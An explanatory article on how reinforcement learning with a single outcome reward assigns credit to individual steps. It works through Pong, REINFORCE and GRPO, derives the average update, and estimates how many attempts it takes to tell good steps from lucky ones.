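# Credit assignment and convergence in reinforcement learning when most early attempts are wrong

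## What is the problem, and what does the learner get to see?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games and Go, simulated animals that run and leap and, more recently, language models that solve mathematics problems and write code. The program receives only a reward for what it did, not the correct answer that comes with every training example in supervised learning. In many tasks the reward comes only once, at the end, after hundreds or thousands of choices.

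Programs trained by reinforcement learning do get good at things, even though they start out doing mostly the wrong thing. When an untrained program succeeds, it has usually taken many wrong steps on the way, and the simplest learning rules reward those steps along with the right ones. We therefore need to explain how programs trained this way improve.

### Learning Pong from wins and losses

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2016) gives a small, well-documented example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where he trained a neural network to play the Atari game Pong. Two paddles bat a ball back and forth; the program moves one and the game's built-in opponent moves the other. At every frame, the program receives the screen image as raw pixels and must choose UP or DOWN. The network calculates a probability of moving UP from the image, and the program chooses UP with that probability and DOWN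 otherwise. A learner's rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities like these, is its *policy*. The program chooses randomly because a learner that always made the same choice would never find out what the other one leads to.

The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when the program's paddle misses, and 0 at every other frame. This is an *outcome reward*, which arrives once, for the final result. An *attempt* (also called a rollout or trajectory) is one complete sequence of actions, from the first frame until the point is won or lost. Karpathy calls each attempt a game, but it is one rally, since a full match of Pong runs to 21 points.

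In his illustration of the training procedure, the network starts with random weights, the million or so adjustable numbers inside it, so the paddle jitters. It plays 100 games of 200 frames each, making 20,000 decisions. Suppose it wins 12 and loses 88. Its *success rate*, the probability that an attempt sampled from the current policy earns the reward, is then about 12 per cent. The program labels each of the 2,400 decisions in the won games +1 and each of the 17,600 in the lost games −1. For each decision, it works out which small change to the weights would make that choice more likely in that position, and multiplies the change by the label. Choices from won games become slightly more probable, and choices from lost games slightly less. The network then plays another 100 games with the altered policy. Methods that raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to the reward that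 followed are called *policy gradient* methods.

Many of those labels are wrong. In a won game, the shot that beat the opponent left the paddle perhaps 20 frames before the point. Nothing the program did after that affected the result, but all of those actions get +1. A clean return at frame 50 gets −1 if the paddle misses the ball at frame 150.

Even so, after three nights of training on a laptop, Karpathy's program played slightly better than the built-in opponent. Training took about 8,000 episodes (here, an episode is a full match of a few dozen games), or roughly 200,000 games in all. The program updated its weights about 800 times, each time pooling the results of some 250 games. Karpathy did little tuning, and more would presumably improve these numbers, but they give a fair idea of how many games it takes to gain modest skill at a very simple task.

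### Credit assignment

Working out which actions in an attempt were responsible for its reward is the *credit assignment problem*. The name comes from Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Minsky observed that a program playing chess or checkers has a definite criterion of success, but each win or loss results from a vast number of internal decisions, and the learner has to divide the credit among them. He quoted Allen Newell, who found it "extremely doubtful" that a win, loss or draw alone held enough information for any learning on a practical time scale.

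A result with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. With a success rate of 12 per cent it carries about half a bit, which the Pong program has to use to judge 200 decisions. The program did learn, so Newell was too pessimistic about Pong, but the 200,000 games it took illustrate the problem that worried him.

Minsky considered the obvious scheme of dividing credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of it. He thought this could work where the decisions were sufficiently independent, but that machines built that way were correspondingly weak problem-solvers. His example was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 random instructions, ran them, and after a success made each instruction more likely to reappear in the same place. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times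 longer than blind guessing would have. Minsky thought this was because the program rewarded instructions one by one, when credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together. Uniform credit can therefore leave a learner worse off than no learning at all. A theory also has to explain why uniform credit did better at Pong.

### The update in one line

Ronald Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, put the procedure into general form under the name REINFORCE. For a learner that receives one reward at the end of each attempt, the rule in modern notation is:

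Δw = α · (r − b) · Σₜ ∂ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂w

Here w is any of the policy's weights, and Δw is its change after the attempt. The learning rate α is a small positive number that scales that change. The reward for the attempt is r, and b is the *baseline*, a reference value subtracted from the reward. At step t the learner sees sₜ and takes action aₜ, to which its policy π had given the probability π(aₜ | sₜ). The derivative measures how strongly, and in which direction, a change in w would alter the logarithm of that probability. Σₜ sums these terms over all the steps of the attempt.

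The factor (r − b) is a single number for the whole attempt. It stands outside the sum and multiplies every step equally, so the formula doesn't distinguish the shot that won the point from the aimless movements afterwards. Williams reported that the version with a single final reward was especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times.

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that all 100 of the Pong games pass through the same position at frame 50, and that UP is the better move there. The policy chooses UP in 40 of the games and wins 8 of them. It chooses DOWN in the other 60 and wins 4. The average reward over the 100 games is −0.76. Subtracting this average as the baseline makes a win count for +1.76 and a loss for −0.24.

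| Move at frame 50 | Games | Won | Lost | Sum of raw labels | Sum after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP (better) | 40 | 8 | 32 | −24 | +6.4 |
| DOWN (worse) | 60 | 4 | 56 | −52 | −6.4 |

With raw labels, the better move, UP, is penalized far more than it is rewarded, because this player loses most of its games whichever move it makes. UP still becomes more likely, because the two moves share a fixed total probability and DOWN is penalized even more. Subtracting the baseline leaves the *advantage*, which is how much better an attempt or action did than the policy does on average. The subtraction doesn't change the average direction of learning, provided the baseline does not depend on the action just taken. But it can make individual updates much less erratic, and Williams found in practice that a baseline that tracks recent rewards can greatly speed up learning.

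### The same rule in language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token is an action, and the policy is the model's set of probabilities for the next token. An attempt is everything the model writes in response to a problem, including any *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Reinforcement learning starts from a *base model* that has already learned from large amounts of human text, so the model starts out much more capable than a policy that acts at random. It may still fail nearly every time on a hard problem.

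In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a program called the *verifier* checks the model's answer. In mathematics it may compare the final answer with a known solution, and for code it may run tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. Its model earned a fixed positive reward if its answer was verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. Before then, the reward for language models usually came from a second model trained on human preferences, whose scores are a noisy guess at what people like. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a verifier's signal is often less noisy, but positive signals may be rare, and the learner has to find them in a very large space of possible answers.

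The best-known algorithm for this kind of training is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is best understood as an answer to the question of where the baseline should come from. The older method that it modifies, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. That network is typically about as large as the language model itself, which is expensive, and it is awkward to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. GRPO does without it. The model writes a whole group of answers to the same problem, 64 of them in DeepSeek's experiment, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline:

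Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of the i-th answer and Aᵢ is its advantage. Every token in the answer receives the same Aᵢ. In *DeepSeekMath*, the rewards came from a learned reward model. In the RLVR version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

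If 8 of the 64 answers in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. The rarer correct answers are, the larger the advantage GRPO gives each one. If every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that practitioners often sample many more answers per problem than with older methods, because each answer's advantage depends on comparison with the rest of its group. The full algorithm also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

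This is close to the method used for Pong. In 2016, Karpathy already advised readers to subtract the mean from the rewards in a batch and divide by the standard deviation. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, which is fairer because an easy problem no longer makes a mediocre answer look good. Its rule for assigning credit within an attempt is still as coarse as the one used for Pong.

### Two statements that seem to conflict

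In the Pong post Karpathy raised the obvious objection himself. If the program returns the ball correctly at frame 50 and loses the point at frame 150, the update discourages the correct return. His reply was that over thousands or millions of games a correct return makes winning slightly more likely, so that on average it sees more positive than negative updates, and the policy ends up doing the right thing. (At a 12 per cent success rate with raw labels this is not literally true, as the −24 in the table shows. It holds once the baseline is in place.)

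Nine years later, in October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that reinforcement learning is "terrible". He gave the example of a language model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred or so times and gets it right three times. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three attempts, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because perhaps a minute of work produces a single number at the end, which is then applied to the whole attempt. He said a person who had solved the problem would go back over the solution and pick out which parts had gone well.

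It isn't obvious that he has changed his mind, since the 2025 complaint is about a single update and the 2016 claim is about the average of many. The table shows both. The program played the worse move, DOWN, in 4 of the games it won, and each time the update made DOWN more likely, by the full weight of a win. But it also played DOWN in 56 games it lost, and the updates add up to −6.4, so together they make DOWN less likely. In the same conversation with Patel, he described the problem as noise and added that the methods the field had before reinforcement learning were much worse. The 2016 post had already called policy gradients a brute-force form of guess-and-check.

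So the two statements are compatible, but this doesn't tell us how many attempts are enough. An average over enough games can be right even if every batch of practical size is far off. The argument from averages also has to hold at each stage of training, including the early stage, when the policy producing the attempts is still bad.

### Correct reasons

Even a learner that wins often may not have learned the right thing. Some steps in a successful attempt merely accompany the success without causing it, such as the twitching of a Pong paddle after the winning shot, or a wrong turn in a solution that later recovered from it. In mathematics, a model can also make two errors that cancel, and a verifier that checks only the final answer will reward both. A learner acts for *correct reasons*, rather than merely collecting reward, when its steps bring about success and would keep doing so in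 new cases. This definition concerns what the steps do, not thoughts or intentions, so it applies to a Pong paddle as well as to a chain of thought.

The second half of that definition is harder to check. The trained Pong program learned to wait for the ball, then dash to hit it with the very edge of the paddle, which sent it off fast and at a steep angle. This tactic wins points against the built-in opponent, which is slow. But 200,000 games against the slow opponent cannot show whether the tactic would work against a quick one, because the rewards in those games would be the same either way.

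The problem is whether a learner that starts out mostly wrong, and receives one number for each whole attempt, can come to act for correct reasons as the rewards accumulate. Williams showed that his learning rule's average update points towards more reward, but said he had no general result about where a learner following it would end up.

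## Why can right steps win when every step in a successful attempt is rewarded?

Williams's update weights every step of an attempt by the same number, so identifying the good steps requires comparing attempts. Because the policy chooses at random, over many attempts it sometimes takes a given step and sometimes takes a different one from the same position. If it succeeds more often after taking the given step, the updates that raise that step's probability outweigh the ones that lower it.

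### The average update to one step

A *softmax policy* keeps one adjustable score, or *logit*, for each action. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, so raising one action's score makes that action more likely and all the others less likely. To keep the algebra short, suppose that each position has its own set of scores. (A neural network shares its weights between positions, so in practice an update in one position also disturbs others.)

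In a given position, the policy takes a particular step with probability p. The attempt succeeds with probability q₁ if the policy takes that step and q₀ if it does something else. Both success rates average over whatever the policy may do afterwards, including mistakes. The reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Raising the step's score by a small amount raises the log-probability of that step by (1 − p) times the amount, and lowers the log-probability of each alternative by p times the amount. Put into Williams's rule, with learning rate α and baseline b, this changes the step's score by

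α(r − b)(1 − p) if the policy took the step, and

−α(r − b)p if it did something else.

The policy takes the step in a fraction p of the attempts, where the reward averages q₁, and does something else in the remaining 1 − p, where it averages q₀. The average change is therefore

p · α(q₁ − b)(1 − p) − (1 − p) · α(q₀ − b)p = α · p(1 − p) · (q₁ − q₀)

The baseline cancels out of the average update. Neither α nor p(1 − p) can be negative, so the average update has the same sign as q₁ − q₀, the success rate with the step minus the success rate without it.

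We can check the formula with the invented Pong table from the previous section. UP won 8 of 40 games (20 per cent) and DOWN won 4 of 60 (about 6.7 per cent). Pong's rewards are +1 and −1, so the gap in average reward is twice the gap in success rate, or about 0.267. Over 100 games, the formula gives 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.267 = +6.4 for the score of UP. Calculating the score from the raw labels gives the same result. UP's total of −24 contributes 0.6 × (−24) = −14.4 and DOWN's total of −52 contributes −0.4 × (−52) = +20.8, which add up to +6.4.

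The comparison works much like a randomised trial. Once the game reaches frame 50, only the policy's random draw decides between UP and DOWN, so the UP games and the DOWN games do not differ systematically in anything that happened earlier. If one group wins more often, the move caused the difference. Outcome rewards can therefore distinguish steps that cause success from steps that merely accompany it. Acting for correct reasons requires this, but it also requires steps that would keep working in new cases. The formula does not cover that second requirement, because q₁ and q₀ describe only the situations that came up in training.

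### Steps that make no difference

The Pong paddle's twitching after the winning shot has no effect on the result, so q₁ equals q₀ and the average update is zero. The updates that reward the twitching in won games cancel those that punish it in lost ones, so training does not discourage the twitching either.

The same applies to some of the wrong turns that Karpathy complained about. If a language model takes a wrong turn but always notices and recovers, the wrong turn uses extra tokens without lowering the chance of a right answer, and the average update to its probability is zero. If the wrong turn lowers the chance of a right answer from 50 per cent to 40, the average update is negative, even though many successful attempts include the wrong turn and each of them makes it more likely.

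A step can also become more common without training raising its score. Suppose a model tends to write "this checks out" after a sound derivation, and the phrase has no effect on the answer. Attempts containing the phrase will succeed more often than attempts without it. But among attempts that have reached the same sound derivation, those with and without the phrase succeed equally often, so on average the phrase's score at that point does not change, and the phrase becomes more common only because sound derivations do.

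Since q₁ − μ = (1 − p)(q₁ − q₀), where μ is the policy's overall success rate, the average change in a step's score is also α · p(q₁ − μ). Every step that does better than average therefore gains score. With more than two alternatives, a step that is only slightly better than average can still lose probability, because the scores of the best steps may rise faster. The updates favour the best available step, and a decent one may gain probability for a while and then lose it.

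### When most rewarded answers contain wrong reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under two assumptions, training a language model on rewarded answers doesn't teach it bad reasoning, even if most of those answers were reached by bad reasoning. The proof concerns whole chains of thought, which are usually the worry with language models.

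They consider one problem and a group of answers to it. Each answer has a chain of thought, which they count as correct if it is logically accurate and complete, and a final answer, which alone determines the reward. Let p now be the probability that the model's reasoning is correct, q₁ the success rate of answers with correct reasoning, and q₀ the success rate of answers with incorrect reasoning. One assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that q₁ is greater than q₀. The other is that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be reliable, and contains both successes and failures. Their Theorem 1 then states that GRPO's advantage is positive on average for correct reasoning and negative for incorrect reasoning:

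average advantage of correct reasoning = (1 − p)(q₁ − q₀) / σ

average advantage of incorrect reasoning = −p(q₁ − q₀) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The mean reward is μ = p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀, and subtracting it from q₁ and from q₀ gives the two numerators.

Suppose a model reasons correctly in only 5 per cent of its answers. Correct reasoning leads to the right final answer 60 per cent of the time (the rest fail through, say, a slip in copying out the result), and incorrect reasoning reaches it 10 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they don't favour the model. Its success rate is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 12.5 per cent, the same as in the earlier GRPO example, so rewarded answers again get about +2.65 each and unrewarded ones about −0.38. The totals for a thousand answers are as follows.

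| Reasoning | Answers | Rewarded | Unrewarded | Total advantage from rewarded answers | Total from unrewarded answers | Net | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 30 | 20 | +79.4 | −7.6 | +71.8 | +1.44 |
| Incorrect | 950 | 95 | 855 | +251.4 | −323.2 | −71.8 | −0.08 |

Of the 125 rewarded answers, 95 (76 per cent) contain wrong reasoning. On their own, the rewarded answers would reinforce wrong reasoning more than three times as much as correct reasoning. But wrong reasoning also accounts for 855 of the 875 failures, and the penalties for those failures more than cancel the reinforcement. On average, an answer with wrong reasoning loses 0.08 and one with correct reasoning gains 1.44.

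Wen and colleagues also split the variance of the reward into a part due to whether the reasoning is correct and a part due to luck within each kind of reasoning. With the numbers above, correct reasoning earns a higher reward on average, but whether the reasoning is correct accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variance.

This theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that q₁ exceeds q₀. Wen and colleagues justify it by saying that pre-training on vast amounts of text gives a model strong logical priors. That is plausible for much of school mathematics, but it remains an assumption about a particular model and set of problems. They acknowledge that it may fail, and that a model's biases may then lead it to right answers by coincidence and be reinforced. They also argue that reinforcement learning rewards logical rigour in language models in a way that it doesn't in older systems,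 such as programs that play Go. The algebra doesn't support that distinction, because the same formula describes the Pong paddle. Language models differ in the reason for expecting the right kind of attempt to do better.

The theorem also doesn't depend on what "correct" means. Wen and colleagues replace "correct and incorrect" with "long and short" and assume that long chains of thought succeed more often. They use this to explain why a model's answers grew longer during training. Any property of a whole answer that correlates with success will have a positive average advantage. At the level of whole answers, there is no longer a randomised trial, because nothing assigned correct reasoning to some answers and withheld it from others. If long answers succeed more often because they contain more checking, length will have a positive advantage too.

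Finally, they conclude that the probability of correct reasoning rises steadily. A positive average advantage isn't quite enough for that. The updates must also be small enough not to overshoot, the groups must be large enough to average out luck, and there must be some assurance that making one answer more likely doesn't make bad answers to other problems more likely through the shared weights.

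### The task-advantage ratio

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) obtain an exact result for individual steps by simplifying the model. Their model solves a problem in a fixed number of steps, S. At each step it picks one of a finite set of operations, called tasks, and the chosen task determines the next token. Their example is long addition, where each column is a small sum whose result feeds into the next. The model can already carry out every task. It only has to learn which one to use at each step, and its only feedback is whether the final output was right.

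For each task at each step they define the *task-advantage ratio*:

ρ = (success rate when the policy picks the task) / (success rate when it doesn't)

In the notation used so far, ρ = q₁/q₀. A ratio above one means that picking the task makes success more likely.

Unlike the training rules above, theirs uses only successful attempts. For each problem, the model keeps trying until an attempt passes the verifier, and the update makes every step of that attempt more likely. The rule doesn't penalise bad steps directly, but probabilities must sum to one, so a step loses probability when a successful attempt uses a different step in its place. On average, a step's score changes in proportion to its share of the successful attempts minus its share of all attempts. In the worked example, correct reasoning makes up 5 per cent of the answers and 24 per cent of the successes, so training on successes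 alone would still make it more likely. Incorrect reasoning makes up 95 per cent of the answers and 76 per cent of the successes, so it would become less likely.

Bayes' rule turns that difference in shares into the formula of their Theorem 5.2:

average change in a task's score = α · γ² · P(task | success) · (1 − P(task)) · (1 − 1/ρ)

The learning rate is α (Barzilai and colleagues use a different letter), and γ is a constant for how strongly a task favours its own token. P(task | success) is the share of successful attempts that use the task at this step, so a step that rarely figures in a success moves slowly. The factor 1 − P(task) is the probability that the policy picks something else, and it shrinks as the policy settles. Only the last factor can change sign. It is positive when ρ is above one, zero when ρ is exactly one and negative when ρ is below one. (If a task never leads to success,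 ρ is zero, the formula breaks down, and the average change is −α · γ² · P(task).)

This is the earlier result on a different scale. If we leave out γ and treat the choice between correct and incorrect reasoning as a single step, the three learning rules give the following results.

| Learning rule | Average change in score, per unit of learning rate | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Williams's rule | p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀) | 0.024 |
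| GRPO with large groups | p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀) / σ | 0.072 |
| Successful attempts only | p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀) / μ | 0.19 |

The last rule and Williams's are equally fast per attempt. The last rule looks eight times as fast only because the comparison leaves out failed attempts. At a success rate of 12.5 per cent, the model needs eight attempts, on average, to produce each success that it trains on.

### From the right direction to the right answer

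One update in the right direction doesn't guarantee that the learner converges, because q₁ and q₀ change as the policy changes. Barzilai and colleagues prove convergence in their Theorem 5.4, but under stronger assumptions.

They assume that the right sequence of tasks always passes the verifier, though other sequences may sometimes pass too. They also assume that no two tasks produce the same token in the same place, so the tokens show which tasks the model used. The demanding assumption is that, at every step, the right task has a ratio of at least 1 + m, where m is a fixed positive margin, and every wrong task has a ratio below one. This must hold for the starting policy and for every policy that gives each right task at least its starting probability. The condition on wrong tasks deals with the complication about decent alternatives, because only the right task's score rises if all the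 others are worse than average. The condition on later policies keeps the comparison from reversing partway through training.

Given all this, the model reaches a success rate of at least 1 − ε, with a probability as close to one as desired, after

T = C · (1 + 1/m) · S² · log(S / min(ε, p₀)) / min(ε, p₀)²

updates. C is a constant and p₀ is the starting probability of the right task at the step where that probability is lowest. One badly underrated step therefore slows down the whole sequence. The margin enters through 1 + 1/m, so a small advantage makes learning slow. The number of updates grows with the square of the number of steps (times a logarithm), so a solution twice as long takes a little more than four times as many updates. That is far better than exponential growth, and Barzilai and colleagues saw the same quadratic trend in simulations.

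The size of the margin can be worked out in two cases. In one, each wrong step leaves a fixed chance λ of still reaching the right answer, independently of the other steps. The ratio for the right task is then 1/λ, however long the solution is, so a model that recovers from errors more often learns less from each one. If a mistake halves the chance of success, the ratio is 2 and the factor 1 + 1/m is also 2. If the model recovers from nine mistakes in ten, the ratio is only about 1.11 and the factor is 10.

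The other case is *parity*. The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of some hidden subset of them. The model goes through the string and decides whether to include each bit. If any decision is wrong, its answer is right exactly half the time. A right decision therefore helps only when all the other decisions are right too, and for a model that starts by choosing at random the margin is 1/2^(d−1). With 20 bits, the right choice raises the success rate from 50 per cent to about 50.0001 per cent. The average update still has the correct sign, but detecting it would take an impractical number of attempts. Minsky explained the failure of Friedberg's program in a similar way. Barzilai and colleagues think parity is not typical of the problems people give to language models, where a partly correct solution usually improves the odds.

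The quadratic growth is in the number of updates, not attempts. In the proof, the number of successful attempts that each update averages over also grows with S², so the total number of successes grows roughly with S⁴. The theorem doesn't count failed attempts, and there may be many of them. Suppose the model picks the right task half the time at each step and each mistake halves its chance of success. Its success rate over S steps is then 0.75^S, so it needs about 315 attempts per success with 20 steps and nearly 1.8 million with 50.

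The constants are also enormous. For ten steps, a starting probability of 10 per cent for each right task, a margin of 1 and a target success rate of 90 per cent, the proof requires nearly 9 million updates, each averaging over about 100 million successes. These figures are upper limits used in the proof, not forecasts, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the amount of training scales than for estimating that amount.

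A more serious gap between theorem and practice is that the simplified model chooses its task at each step by step number alone, using separate scores for each step. A real language model's choice depends on the problem and the text it has written so far, and every step shares the same weights. Barzilai and colleagues list measuring the ratio in realistic language models as an open problem.

### Do outcome rewards amplify errors?

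Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) claim to have proved the opposite in *AgenticRAG-R1*. Their system trains a language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several rounds, and lets it summarise or delete its earlier notes. In an appendix theorem called "Error Amplification under Outcome-Only Rewards", they argue that if every step shares equally in the final reward, training makes erroneous steps more likely, and the effect accumulates over successive updates.

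Their proof begins with an attempt of T steps that earns a reward above zero, so each step implicitly receives 1/T of it. One step is an error that lowers the chance of success, but the update still raises its probability. The proof is correct up to this point, and it formalizes Karpathy's complaint. They then define the misallocated credit as the difference between what the step received and what it contributed, multiply it by the number of training iterations, and conclude that the erroneous step becomes steadily more likely.

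That last conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument counts only the updates from attempts that both contained the error and earned a reward, and treats training as a long run of such updates. It leaves out two kinds of update that make the error less likely. The first comes from attempts that contain the error and fail, which GRPO gives a negative advantage. A footnote sets GRPO's normalisation aside "for simplicity", which removes these updates, because with rewards between 0 and 1 and no baseline, a failure changes nothing. The second comes from attempts that succeed without the error, which make the alternative more likely even under the simplified rule. The proof starts from an expectation that includes these attempts, but then drops them. Restoring them makes the average update proportional to p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀) again, which is negative for any step that lowers the success rate.

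In the table for the thousand answers, incorrect reasoning received +251.4 from rewarded answers and −323.2 from unrewarded ones. The proof in effect counts only the first number.

So the theorem holds for a single update but not for the average. Jiang and colleagues train their own system with GRPO, so their experiments include the updates set aside in the footnote. Those experiments do show a benefit from judging intermediate steps. When they removed the scores that a second language model gave to searches and memory operations, the average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answers) on seven sets of questions fell from 33.55 to 19.94. Amplified errors would explain the drop, but so would the slow, noisy learning expected when a single reward covers many steps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

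A narrower version of the claim is true. If a step is logically wrong but still raises the success rate, training will keep reinforcing it. Whether a wrong step raises the success rate depends on both how the policy continues after it and what the verifier accepts.

### What the argument needs

The policy has to take the right step at least occasionally. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when p is zero, and close to zero when p is tiny, because the learner then has almost nothing to compare. It is also zero when p is one, so training can't correct an error that the policy always makes. GRPO also needs at least one success in the group. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, lists this requirement among the basic limitations of RLVR.

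The right step also has to raise the success rate under the current policy. Both q₁ and q₀ depend on what the model does next, and a weak model may follow a good step with a bad one. For example, setting up a proof by induction doesn't help a model that can't complete one, and a cruder method that it can finish may score better for now. If the starting policy is poor enough, the ratio can fall below one, and then the averages favour the wrong step.

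The learner also has to average over enough attempts. In the worked example, 3 per cent of the answers both reason correctly and earn the reward. A group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, contains about two such answers on average, and roughly one group in seven contains none. In a group with none, every rewarded answer came from wrong reasoning, so the update favours wrong reasoning, even though the average over all groups strongly favours correct reasoning.

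## How many attempts does it take to tell a good step from a lucky one?

Each batch of attempts gives only an estimate of the average update, so a small batch can reinforce a useless or harmful step by chance. How often this happens depends on how many attempts there are, how much difference the step makes and how often the learner succeeds.

### Counting the attempts

From here on, p is the success rate and d is the difference a step makes to it (q₁ − q₀ in the earlier notation). Suppose we have n attempts that include the step and n that don't. The result of one attempt has variance p(1 − p), so a success rate measured over n attempts has variance p(1 − p)/n. When we subtract one measured rate from the other, their variances add. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is therefore √(2p(1 − p)/n). Setting d equal to two standard errors and solving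 for n gives

n = 8p(1 − p) / d²

attempts with the step and as many without it.

The learner makes this same comparison. If the baseline is the batch's average reward, the update to a step's score is proportional to the measured difference in success rates, so the update and the difference have the same sign. With n attempts on each side, a batch moves the step's score in the wrong direction about 2 per cent of the time.

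If a step raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, the midpoint p is 0.55 and n is 198, or about 400 attempts in all. A step that raises the success rate from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent gives the same relative gain, but n is about 21,800, or about 44,000 attempts in all, which is 110 times as many. The number of successes needed only roughly doubles, from 220 to 480, but the learner has to make far more failed attempts to collect them.

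These totals assume that the policy takes the step in half of its attempts. If it takes the step in a fraction f of them, the total is 4p(1 − p) / (d² · f(1 − f)). For a step that appears in 5 per cent of attempts, the total rises from 400 to about 2,100. Large effects take far fewer attempts to detect. About 80 answers would be enough in the invented example where correct reasoning made up 5 per cent of the answers and raised the success rate from 10 to 60 per cent.

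The attempts needn't all come in one batch. Karpathy's Pong program won about 12 per cent of its games early on. At that rate, the formula gives about 3,200 games for a move that the program made half the time and that raised its chance of winning by a fifth. The program updated after every 250 games or so, and a batch of that size would change the move's probability in the wrong direction about 29 per cent of the time. But 13 batches add up to 3,200 games, and the program trained on about 800. The errors cancel across updates as they do within a batch, provided the learning rate is low enough that a few bad updates don't change the policy much. The same games also test every other move made in them, so the program doesn't need another 3,200 for each one, though long attempts add noise.

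### Groups with no success in them

GRPO can learn from a group of attempts only if the group contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

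At a success rate of 1 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success and so produce no update. Of the groups that contain a success, 93 per cent contain exactly one. That attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. A single success gives almost no basis for telling its sound steps from its lucky guesses.

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many attempts at a problem are needed to get at least one success and one failure, since a group without both gives no update. At a success rate of 50 per cent, it takes three attempts on average. At 1 per cent it takes 100, and a 90 per cent chance of getting both takes 229. The paper also reports a training run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, made 8 attempts at each of 256 problems per update. Early in training, the share of groups in which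 every attempt failed peaked near 95 per cent. Later the model began to solve some problems on every attempt, and those groups gave no update either. By 1,000 updates, only about 20 per cent of the attempts were contributing to training.

A larger survey gives a less extreme picture. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, took 215,608 mathematics problems for which the success rate of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts was already on record. From those rates they calculated how many groups would be all right or all wrong: 44 per cent with groups of 8, 32 per cent with groups of 16 and 17 per cent with groups of 64. They call 11.2 per cent of the problems irreducible, because the model got them right either every time or never. That is probably too pessimistic, since a problem with a true success rate of 1 per cent has about an even chance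 of showing no success in 64 attempts. (A success rate of exactly zero is a different problem, which no group size can solve.)

### How much information is in a result?

Patel has made a similar argument in terms of information. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1 per cent of the time. If it is shown the right answer, as in supervised learning, it gains −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. If it receives only feedback on whether its own answer was right, it gains at most 0.08 bits on average. Both methods give one bit when the success rate is 50 per cent.

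The 0.08 bits is an average of two very different amounts. A success at this level provides the full 6.6 bits, but it comes once in 100 attempts, and each of the 99 failures provides only about 0.014 bits because failure was already very likely. Patel also assumes that improving the success rate tenfold takes roughly the same amount of computation at any level. If so, a model that starts with a success rate near zero would spend most of its training at levels where each attempt provides very little information. The 0.08 figure doesn't depend on this assumption.

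In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimates that a model learning to predict ordinary text in pre-training can gain up to 16 bits of information from each token early on and about 3 bits by the end. With an outcome reward, the model may gain at most one bit from thousands of tokens.

Patel qualifies the comparison by saying that the bits from reinforcement learning, though few, are very valuable. Pre-training teaches a model what internet text looks like, which is only indirectly related to doing useful work, and that text rarely includes the thinking by which someone noticed and corrected a mistake. But he adds that the valuable bits are still available only over a small part of the range of success rates.

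*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies to both of them. Its author at first accepted Ord's reasoning but was puzzled that reinforcement learning often produces large gains in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes visible gains in ten. The essay proposes that most of what a model learns from predicting tokens is unrelated to succeeding at the task and so acts as noise, whereas a pass or fail result reflects only success at the task. As support, it points out that training a model to imitate its own successful answers gives it a signal on every token, yet works less well than policy gradients. The author calls the essay speculative and gives no measurements. The essay also accepts Patel's main point, that pre-training has to bring the success rate up to a reasonable level first.

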